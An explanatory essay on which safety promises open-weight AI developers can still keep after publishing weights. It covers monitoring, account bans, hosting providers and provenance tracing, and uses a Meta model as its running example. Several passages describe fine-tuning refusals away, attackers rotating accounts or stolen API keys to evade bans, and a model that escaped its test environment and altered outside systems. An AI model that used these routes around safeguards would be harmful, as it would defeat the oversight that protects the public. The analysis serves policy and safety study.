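# Safety promises that open-weight AI developers cannot make or keep after release

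## What open weights are and what developers usually promise

An open-weight model is an AI model that the public can download, run and alter. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. Anyone with the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can use the model without anything more from the company that made it.

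OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private and sell access to the models, as Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Users send their requests to servers that the developer or its partners run. Many of the developers' safety promises, such as watching for misuse and banning the people responsible, depend on controlling those servers. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control over every downloaded copy, so those promises lose some or all of their force.

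People who hold the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training that alters how an existing model behaves, usually with far fewer examples than the original training took, and it produces a derivative model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records. Other people fine-tune models to remove safeguards, meaning any measures intended to prevent harmful use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically for that purpose.

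Meta has released both open-weight and closed models. Its Llama models, first released in February 2023, had open weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, though Quartz reported that the company hoped to open later versions. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models that run on a laptop. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intends to keep closed, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

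### One request, followed three ways

Suppose a programmer gives a model some code and asks it to find a security hole and write a program that exploits it. A company testing its own product might want this, and so might a criminal.

If the programmer uses Muse Wonder, the request goes to Meta, which offers the model through its API (an interface that lets other software send requests over the internet) and through a coding tool, Muse Code (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). A developer in this position can see the request and the account it came from, and it has several chances to refuse. It can check customers' identities and turn some away before they send anything. A filter can block the request before it reaches the model, the model may decline because the developer trained it to decline such requests, and a second filter can block the answer before it reaches the customer. The developer can also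 act later if it checks its logs and finds, for example, forty similar requests from one account. It can also stop the service for everyone by switching the model off or replacing it with an older version.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has a longer list of these powers, including rate limits and updates to safeguards, and concludes that a developer loses all of them for any downloaded copy. Even companies that sell API access have a limited view of what happens downstream, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the non-profit-style enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If the programmer is using another firm's app, the developer may see that firm's account but know nothing about the programmer.

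Now suppose the programmer has downloaded Muse Spark Open. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes. Two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studios, with the most memory Apple offers, hold about a terabyte together, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents that pair as enough to run the whole model. The request stays on the programmer's machines, so nobody at Meta sees it, and there is no account to check. The developer can publish filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues consider them trivial for the user to disable.

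That leaves the model's own trained refusals. Meta evidently planned for this. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a Meta team describes extra safety training to make the open version more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The programmer can still try to fine-tune the refusals away. Only the programmer can stop the service, by shutting down the machines. Meta could take down its download page, and Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, could remove its copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such removals are a real barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated ones can find a copy that somebody kept.

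Hardware requirements still prevent some people from using open models. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest ones take so much computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But needing two desktop computers to run a model seems a fairly low barrier. The argument is stronger for fine-tuning, which usually takes much more memory for a model of this size.

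The programmer's third option is to use Muse Spark Open through a hosting provider, a company that runs the model for customers but did not develop it. Meta named seven API platforms at launch, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. Requests then go to the provider's servers, so the provider can log or filter them, close the programmer's account or stop offering the model. Unless Meta has some arrangement with the provider, it cannot see the requests or cut off access. A customer banned by one provider can try another or download the weights.

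So the same open-weight model can have monitored and unmonitored users at the same time. The developer can't monitor downloaded copies, and for copies on other companies' servers, it relies on whatever monitoring those companies choose or have agreed to do.

### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", a term borrowed from software. Open-source software comes with its source code, so other programmers can read, change and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has also written a definition for AI, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

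Most open-weight releases leave out the training code and the data. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, a post prompted by a Meta release, Marcus compares this to giving someone a cake without the recipe. They can add icing but can't change what went into the batter. Licences also differ. Kitson reports that Muse Glimmer carries Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, while Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use it free. A permissive licence on the weights would not by itself meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the code and data information would still be missing.

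These distinctions make little difference to a developer's control after release. Weights are enough to run a model and to alter it, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where they become public. Licence terms give the developer a legal claim against people who break them, which is of some use against a company that can be located. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that it is of much more use than that. They cite the allegation that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

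The missing training data matters more when outsiders want to check what the developer did before release. Marcus gives the example of a regulator who wants to know what a model's training data contained about bioweapons but cannot see it. If a developer promises to filter out such material, outsiders can use the open weights to test the model for knowledge of bioweapons, but they have to trust the developer that the filtering was done.

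### What developers promise, and when

Developers' safety promises vary in wording and strictness, but about a dozen recur in discussions of risk management. The table sorts them by when they fall due and lists what a developer needs in order to keep each one.

| Promise | Falls due | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Before release | Control of training |
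| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | Before release | The finished model and competent testers |
| Withhold a model that crosses a risk threshold | Before release | The decision to release |
| Release in stages, starting with limited access | Before and at release | The decision to release |
| Publish test results and the reasons for release | At release | Its own records |
| Set terms of use | At release | Ownership of the model |
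| Monitor usage | During use | Sight of requests |
| Ban abusive accounts | During use | Accounts, and no other way in |
| Respond to incidents | During use | Reports of harm, and a way to fix copies in use |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | During use | Control of every copy |
| Limit fine-tuning | During use | Control over who can alter the weights |
| Review the company's safety framework | During use, on a schedule | Its own staff |

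A risk threshold, in the third row, is a level of dangerous capability that triggers set measures under a developer's safety framework, the document that describes how it will handle severe risks. Pre-release promises fall due before or at release, and post-release promises fall due while people are using the model.

A developer can keep its pre-release promises whether or not it then publishes the weights. Almost all the promises that open weights make difficult to keep are in the lower half of the table, but the due date is only a rough guide. A yearly review of a safety framework falls due long after release, and a developer can carry it out without running any servers. A developer of open weights can keep only part of a promise to respond to incidents, since it can accept reports, investigate them and publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it. A better test for each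 promise is whether the developer needs control of the running model to keep it. Tse and colleagues do something similar for risk management procedures. They go through an existing framework that assumes a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and mark where the assumption fails for open weights.

If promises about what happens after release are weak, those covering the period before release have to do more to limit risk. Tse and colleagues therefore want the capability levels that trigger action to be set more conservatively for open-weight models, because a hosted model's safeguards and access limits can reduce some of the risk. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to focus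 on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward. Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model in August 2026 and published its weights in October. Between those two releases, Meta was able to keep every promise in the table.

### Broken promises and three things that look like them

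A breachable promise is a commitment specific enough to be broken and within the developer's power to keep. Each condition excludes many developer statements. In October 2026 Meta wrote that a full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open would be "available soon". This statement of intent may be sincere, but it sets no deadline, so there is no particular day on which it would become false. By contrast, Meta commits in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* to review the document "at least annually". Meta can do this, and a year without a review would break the promise.

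When a developer has not done something the public might expect of it, there are four possibilities. This division is an inference from the situations described in the works discussed so far, none of which divides the subject this way.

The simplest is a **broken** promise, a breachable one that the developer failed to keep. For example, Meta would have broken its promise if it let a year go by without reviewing its framework. Detection, when someone outside the company discovers the breach, is a separate event and may never happen.

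In other cases, the developer never made the promise. Özcan and colleagues complain that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight series at the time without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. They add that the framework contained no commitment to publish one. That may be poor practice, but it did not break a promise. Meta changed the practice for at least one later model. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark, a published account of the company's risk work on that model.

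A promise can also be **impossible to keep**, such as a promise to recall every downloaded copy of a model or to ban a user who runs the model at home. A developer can keep or break the promise "we will suspend accounts that we find building weapons" for Muse Wonder, but can't keep it for a downloaded copy of Muse Spark Open. If a developer promises to monitor a model for as long as people use it and later publishes the weights, it can't excuse itself by saying that monitoring has become impossible. It could have kept the promise by not publishing the weights, so publishing them seems to be the breach.

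Finally, a developer may have **kept a promise that nobody outside can check**. Özcan and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot verify whether companies carry out their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work. Even Meta's yearly review could be such a promise, because a review that led to no changes might leave no public trace. Outsiders cannot tell a promise like this from a broken one that escaped detection. Open weights make some claims easier to check. Tse and colleagues list as a benefit that independent researchers can compare a developer's claims about a model with its behavior. Researchers can directly test a claim about trained refusals, but not a claim that staff read the logs of a hosted model every morning.

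## Three views of what a clean record means

A developer has a clean record if nobody has shown that it broke a safety promise. When all of a company's models run on its own servers, that record covers many decisions about logs, accounts and incidents. People who write about open weights disagree about how much responsibility for such decisions a developer still has after release, and about what should replace the rest. Their arguments suggest three readings of a clean record, but all three are inferences, because none of these writers discusses what such a record is worth.

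### Publishing the weights gives up the means of keeping promises

Casper and colleagues give the technical basis for this view by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the copies already downloaded would have kept working.

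The comparison also shows why a clean record might mean little. OpenAI could have left the faulty GPT-4o running, and the public could have blamed it for doing so. It cannot withdraw downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so its clean record with them is no evidence of how it behaves when it can withdraw a model. It may also never learn of a problem with those copies, because it cannot see how people use them.

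Casper and colleagues want a mix of open and proprietary models, and they say it is unclear how much risk the open ones add. They also warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

Some online commenters on safety frameworks make a stronger argument, that releasing a model's weights can itself break a developer's commitments. They are concerned with scaling policies, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Such a policy might commit a developer to enforce its usage rules and to check fine-tuned versions of its model for harmful behavior. Publishing the weights would then break the policy immediately, even if nobody ever misused the model. These commenters worry that open-weight developers will copy a policy written for hosted models without noticing this problem.

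If they are right, a developer in this position doesn't have a clean record to interpret. But the argument depends on the policy's wording. A company that promised to monitor only the models it hosts would not break that promise by publishing weights, although it would have promised much less.

Whether a release breaks a promise is separate from whether it does harm, as the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* shows. The essay followed Anthropic's statement that the company could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The essay estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that open-weight models with this ability would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a serious pandemic. It still argues that releasing them would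 probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to prevent an AI takeover, which the writer considers a much larger danger.

Yet the same essay supports pressing companies to keep the policies they already have. If a company says it will not publish weights above some capability level and then publishes them, it has broken its word, even if the reader is glad to have the model.

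### The promises that matter move to the release decision

Özcan and colleagues agree that open weights have "no undo button". They conclude that developers should have to justify a release before publishing, and they propose a system of tiers in which a model is only as open as the evidence of its safety allows. Most models could still have open weights. If a model exceeded a defined risk threshold but was useful to science, its developer could give the weights to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people might use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could experiment without obtaining the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might not qualify for any open tier.

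Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight model Inkling, describes a similar process in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Access starts with a limited group using an API and widens to monitored public use. It can also include fine-tuning on the company's servers, where the company can still monitor users and cut them off. At each stage, the company intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. But it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, and until it does, an outsider would find it hard to show that a release came too early.

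MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to check these decisions. The US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes those with open weights. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against this exclusion, using Meta as an example. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured something, and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began offering the model through its API. At the time, it was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from the same rigorous testing just because its weights would be open.

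A common objection is that reviewing open models would be pointless because people can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes, so the government would be testing a different model from the one criminals use. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs). This reply is not very strong, since fine-tuning a closed model normally goes through a service the developer can monitor. It would be better to test a version without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

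Another objection is that nobody could enforce a ban on a model that failed its review, because copies spread around the world so quickly. MacCarthy answers that people generally need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and US law can reach both. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to look for it. It would do less to stop a determined attacker, as would removing a model from download sites. MacCarthy concedes that foreign facilities are the real gap, which he hopes to narrow through cooperation with China.

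If the important promises concern release, a clean record can be informative, but only if the developer might have decided not to release the model. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. A company that promises no tests can publish untested models and keep its record clean. So a clean record is hard to interpret without knowing what the company promised to test and which results would have stopped the release.

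The tests may also be too imprecise for the decisions that depend on them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes OpenAI's assessment of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to the paper, withholding a model takes more confidence in evaluations than current methods can provide. A developer could therefore keep a promise to withhold every model above a threshold and still publish a dangerous one because its tests had placed that model just below the threshold.

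### Openness does part of the work of promises

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worries less about losing control of a model than about one company or government having too much control. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he rejects the idea that a developer could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence (an AI more capable than humans). He argues that people want different things, so any such system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He would rather give superintelligence to everyone, so that people and institutions can check one another.

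Zuckerberg gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he expects the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where a sole owner of the technology could break into almost any system, but widespread access would let people find and repair the weaknesses. He argues that defenders should have the advantage because they have more computing power to run the same models. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes an earlier statement of his that institutions with more computing power could check bad actors who had less, as long as everyone had similar generations of models.

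On this account, developers should not have wanted some of the control they lose by publishing weights. Zuckerberg says the greatest danger to keeping people in charge comes when leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also promises a private mode for Meta's AI agents "where even Meta cannot see or grant access to your information", which would presumably restrict monitoring even on models that Meta hosts. In the same essay, he asks AI labs to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but he does not explain how a company could do this while offering such a mode.

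Supporters of open weights also expect outsiders to do some of the checking. Tse and colleagues note that a public release brings in a wider range of evaluators, who can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would. In July 2026, Meta was among the first signatories of an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026) counts 235 signatory companies in *Open letters about AI development*. The letter warns that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe". Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also signed, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

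Another argument for open weights is ownership, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents while staying neutral on whether governments should allow such models. Users can really own an open-weight AI, whereas a company that hosts a model lets people use it temporarily and on the company's terms. A user who values this independence would probably see a developer's power to ban accounts or withdraw the model as a drawback.

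None of this shows that a particular model is safe to publish. To make that case, developers often use the **marginal-risk argument**, which compares the harm people could do using the new model to the harm they could already do without it. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add little risk.

OpenAI used this comparison for gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after publication. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of its own closed model o3 that lacked the usual refusals. The altered o3 represented the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

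Thinking Machines similarly concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, after internal tests, outside testing by four organizations and an attempt to fine-tune away the model's refusals. But it does not treat matching existing models as sufficient. A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still be easier to run or customize, which might put the same harmful ability within reach of more people.

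Another problem is the baseline, which Özcan and colleagues call a moving target because every release changes what the next developer compares its model with. Suppose that each of ten successive models makes some kind of attack 3 percent easier than the one before. Each developer could call its own contribution small, but together the ten models would make the attack about 34 percent easier. The argument is also least useful to the developer that releases the most capable model, because no equally capable model is available for comparison.

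Zuckerberg's reasoning looks weaker for biology than for court cases. A lawyer can answer another lawyer, but having the same AI that an attacker has doesn't make anyone immune to a virus. He admits there are few precedents for judging the danger, and proposes controls on physical materials and faster development of cures. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but for open weights an adjustment could change only later releases. Platformer objects more broadly that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a matter of who has power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all.

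If openness is what protects people, a clean record of promises is less informative than what independent researchers have found in the model and whether its release has led to serious harm. Özcan and colleagues explicitly reject the inference that a long period without a disaster is reassuring, because newer models can do things that older ones could not.

Zuckerberg doesn't rely on openness alone, however. He writes in his essay that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He has also kept the option of keeping models closed. According to Fortune (2025), he said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model.

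### Where the three views part

The disagreement about control after release is mostly about who besides the developer could exercise it. All sides can accept that Meta cannot supervise a copy of Muse Spark Open on somebody's own machine. MacCarthy would have the government act through cloud companies and download sites. Zuckerberg relies on a large population of defenders, which will only work if they can repair systems faster than attackers can exploit them. Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, says it is uncertain whether such models favor attackers or defenders.

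They would also differ on how many promises Meta can still make. Its promises about closed models such as Muse Wonder are unaffected. The reasoning of Casper and colleagues implies that Meta could promise little about downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open. Özcan and colleagues would add commitments about testing and release, and the board's review belongs with these. Zuckerberg might agree with that count but be less troubled by the promises Meta can't make.

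Outsiders can check only some promises. They cannot see how carefully Meta's board reviewed a release, for example, unless Meta tells them. MacCarthy's government review would let someone outside the company check before publication. Özcan and colleagues write that, without common standards, "we can only take their word for it" when developers make their own safety judgments.

Suppose Meta gets through 2027 without any known broken promise about Muse Spark Open. Someone who follows Casper and colleagues could say that Meta had few chances to break one after October 2026. Özcan and colleagues would probably want to know which test results would have made Meta keep the weights private, and MacCarthy would ask who besides Meta had seen the results. Zuckerberg would have reason to look beyond Meta's conduct to what people had done with the model and how well others had defended themselves.

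## Usage monitoring and account bans

A developer that runs its own servers can search millions of ordinary requests for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In those six months, banned users filed 52,000 appeals and the company reversed 1,700 bans.

### From a request to a ban

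Monitoring starts with the records that reach the developer with each request, normally an account, a time and an internet address, and often a payment card. Software called a classifier flags activity that resembles known kinds of misuse. Other leads come from people, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as working alongside its automated detection. Investigators then examine the suspicious accounts, look for others run by the same people and ban them.

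Linking accounts often matters more than examining any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. A pattern that regular would be recognizable from any account. Anthropic expected the person to come back, so it built detections around the operation's behavior.

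Some misuse is almost impossible to see in a single conversation. In another of Anthropic's cases, the operators of a group of dating apps used its model, Claude, to play thousands of invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with nothing to show that the customer was paying to talk to someone who didn't exist. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Trained refusals, which are among the safeguards built into downloaded weights, did very little here.

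When the model runs on a user's own machine, the developer has no usage records or accounts to investigate, link or ban. A classifier published with the weights can still help a little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* considers such tools useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. But the classifier's warnings go to the person running the model.

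### The influence operations that OpenAI found

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. Both had supported covert propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian group worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It appeared to control a research organization, the Social Research Center, through an invented person, and the center's local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

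OpenAI could see much of this work in the operators' use of ChatGPT. The Russian operators wrote mainly in Russian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They asked for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, as saying that this shortcut "helped get them caught". The Iranian operators wrote mostly in Persian and used ChatGPT to polish articles, draft pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments.

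In one of the Russian reports, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet had reported on one of these events. A Polish news story about it then led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads, the highest rating it has given so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

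OpenAI had to check these reports against outside evidence because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Usage logs record what users type, which can include exaggerated claims to their bosses.

The bans achieved less than the investigation. They closed the accounts, but the center's staff had written most of its original material themselves and could go on doing so. The fake journalists' articles were already published. When NPR reported the story, posts by one of them were still up in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, though another outlet, Middle East Monitor, had removed the fake authors' pages. OpenAI also passed information to the authorities, and much of the benefit seems to have come from telling other people what the logs contained.

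### The same operations with an open-weight model

If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have seen none of the drafts, pitches or internal reports, and the operators wouldn't have needed VPNs to reach the model. A small model would probably have been good enough, because writing memos and polishing articles doesn't take the most advanced AI.

Others could still have found what they published. Fact-checkers and officials had already denied some of the Russian fakes. One of the Iranian journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be American, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that X's public information linked his account to an Android app for West Asia and that Instagram's placed him in Iran. Anyone suspicious of Hoskins could have looked this up without access to ChatGPT.

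The Russian operation would probably have been much harder to trace. A journalist could have discovered that the email to the Peruvian schools was fake without learning who sent it. The internal reports connected the school event, the research center and other activities to one group. Without them, outsiders might have found only unconnected oddities in several countries.

Both groups chose a monitored service that was closed to their countries, even though they could have downloaded a model. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but convenience is a plausible reason. Their choice suggests that a developer that hosts its models will keep catching some people who could have avoided monitoring. It is weak evidence about how many do avoid it, since people who run their own models don't appear in threat reports.

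### How people get around bans

Monitoring of hosted models has many gaps too, and a fair comparison with open weights has to account for them. For example, banned users can open new accounts. In 2026, operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

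Attackers can also use somebody else's account, in which case a ban first affects the account's owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The attacker's program rotated among the keys so its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

Banned users can also switch models. OpenAI wrote about a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024 and was still banning its accounts a year later. By then the operators were also using other companies' tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they may use different models at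 different points in their work. They can fall back on an open-weight model, which nobody can ban them from using.

Banned users can open new accounts, which makes bans a weaker safeguard but doesn't weaken the case for monitoring. Each new account on a hosted service creates records that give the developer another chance to notice misuse. The records are also useful after a ban. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, classified the users' actions using a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and contributed some of the results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches. A developer of open weights can't compile a study like that from downloaded copies.

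### What hosting providers can see

Some monitoring is still possible after a developer publishes the weights. The hosting providers that Meta named when it launched Muse Spark Open include the three mentioned earlier and Baseten, Modal, Nebius and OpenRouter, and each could run classifiers and ban customers.

It is unclear whether Meta would find out if a host such as Groq banned a customer for writing malware. Meta's launch announcement does not mention any duty on hosts to keep logs, look for misuse or report it to Meta, though the licence or private contracts could impose such duties. Each host also has its own terms for customers.

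Even careful hosts would each see only part of what was happening. If the person in Bangladesh had spread 29 accounts across seven hosts, each host would have had about four to examine. The hosts could share findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with other companies, but rival hosts would have to agree on what to share about their customers.

Middlemen make monitoring even harder. OpenRouter, for example, passes customers' requests to other companies that run the models, and those companies may know little about who sent them. Users, in turn, can't be sure who sees their requests when a model runs on someone else's servers, whether or not its weights are public. According to Anthropic's report, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance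 data about one person, believing that Moonshot's model Kimi would analyze it, but the data went to Anthropic, an American company.

The weights of Muse Spark Open are also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer who runs a private copy on rented machines falls between the two situations. The cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it would not normally read the requests.

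### Tracing downloaded copies

Download counts are the easiest figures to get, but they are a poor measure of use. A company may download a model repeatedly for testing, or download it once and serve thousands of customers. The counts also miss copies that people pass to each other. They are better for comparing models' popularity. Casper and colleagues used Hugging Face's statistics this way to choose ten widely downloaded model families to study.

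Sites like Hugging Face also show some of what people do with a model, because many users publish their altered versions. Casper and colleagues point to searches for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. A developer could run the same searches for versions of its own model every week, but would miss any that users kept private or published under a name that didn't reveal the change.

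Provenance researchers try to identify a model without relying on its label. One method is watermarking, which adds a hidden signal. Some watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, so a user can remove them by changing that software. Others are built into the weights, either as a faint numerical pattern or as an unusual response to a particular input. These are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary changes to a model made the watermarks in its text undetectable. The changes included fine-tuning, merging several models, and quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory.

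Another method, heritage inference, compares the weights of two models to work out whether one came from the other. Researchers have used it to reconstruct family trees of models. Comparing two models takes fairly little computation, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. Current methods mostly can't handle merged models, which have several parents, and they also work poorly when someone deliberately hides a model's origin.

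The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting, and thinks the main barrier to adoption is building them into the sites that distribute models. A fingerprint can help identify who was at the scene of a known crime, but it doesn't alert anyone that a crime has happened. Similarly, if investigators seized a server full of propaganda, they might use heritage inference to learn that the model on it came from Muse Spark Open, but Meta would have had no warning.

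Few developers seem to be working on provenance, at least publicly. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the technical reports for 16 open-weight models or model families, including gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and several image and video generators. They caution that a developer may have used a technique without reporting it.

### Monitoring promises that an open-weight developer can still make

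A developer cannot keep a promise to "monitor our open models for misuse" once copies are downloaded, and the promise is too vague to check even for copies the developer hosts. The developer could replace it with narrower promises. The wording below, including the numbers, is illustrative and does not come from any developer's policy.

| Possible wording | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
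| "We will offer each model on our own servers for at least 60 days before publishing its weights, and report the misuse we found by the day of release." | Compare the two dates and look for the report. |
| "Every January and July, we will publish the number of accounts we banned on our own servers, the reasons, and the results of appeals." | Look for the figures on the due date. An auditor would have to confirm them. |
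| "We will name as hosting partners only companies that must keep request logs for 30 days and report serious misuse to us within 72 hours. We will publish that contract clause." | Read the clause and ask the hosts whether they signed it. |
| "Every three months, we will search Hugging Face for altered versions of our model and publish the results with our search terms." | Repeat the search. |
| "We will publish a tool that identifies our weights, with its error rates after fine-tuning and quantization." | Test the tool on altered copies. |

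The 60-day monitored period before release comes closest to what the developer of a hosted model can offer, because the developer has all the usage records during that time. The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring how people use a model at each stage of a gradual release. But someone planning serious misuse can wait for the weights, so two months without signs of such misuse would be only mildly reassuring.

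The clause for hosting partners would probably help the most after release, because it covers people who choose convenience over secrecy. However, some customers choose open-weight models so that the developer can't learn what they do with them, and 30 days of logs would put them off. If the licence lets any company host the model, those customers could move to a host that never signed the clause.

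Publishing ban figures is easier, and Anthropic already does. But an outsider can't work out from a total of 1.45 million bans how much misuse Anthropic missed. An open-weight developer's figure would also leave out everyone using the model elsewhere. If bans fell after the developer published the weights, people might be behaving better or might have downloaded the model.

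## Withdrawing a model and responding to incidents

When a model does harm, its developer has to take roughly five steps: learn of the harm (from its own logs or from the news, for example), contain it, repair the model, notify other people and report to the authorities. Publishing the weights hinders some of these steps more than others, because some depend much more on the developer running the model.

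### How OpenAI undid an update

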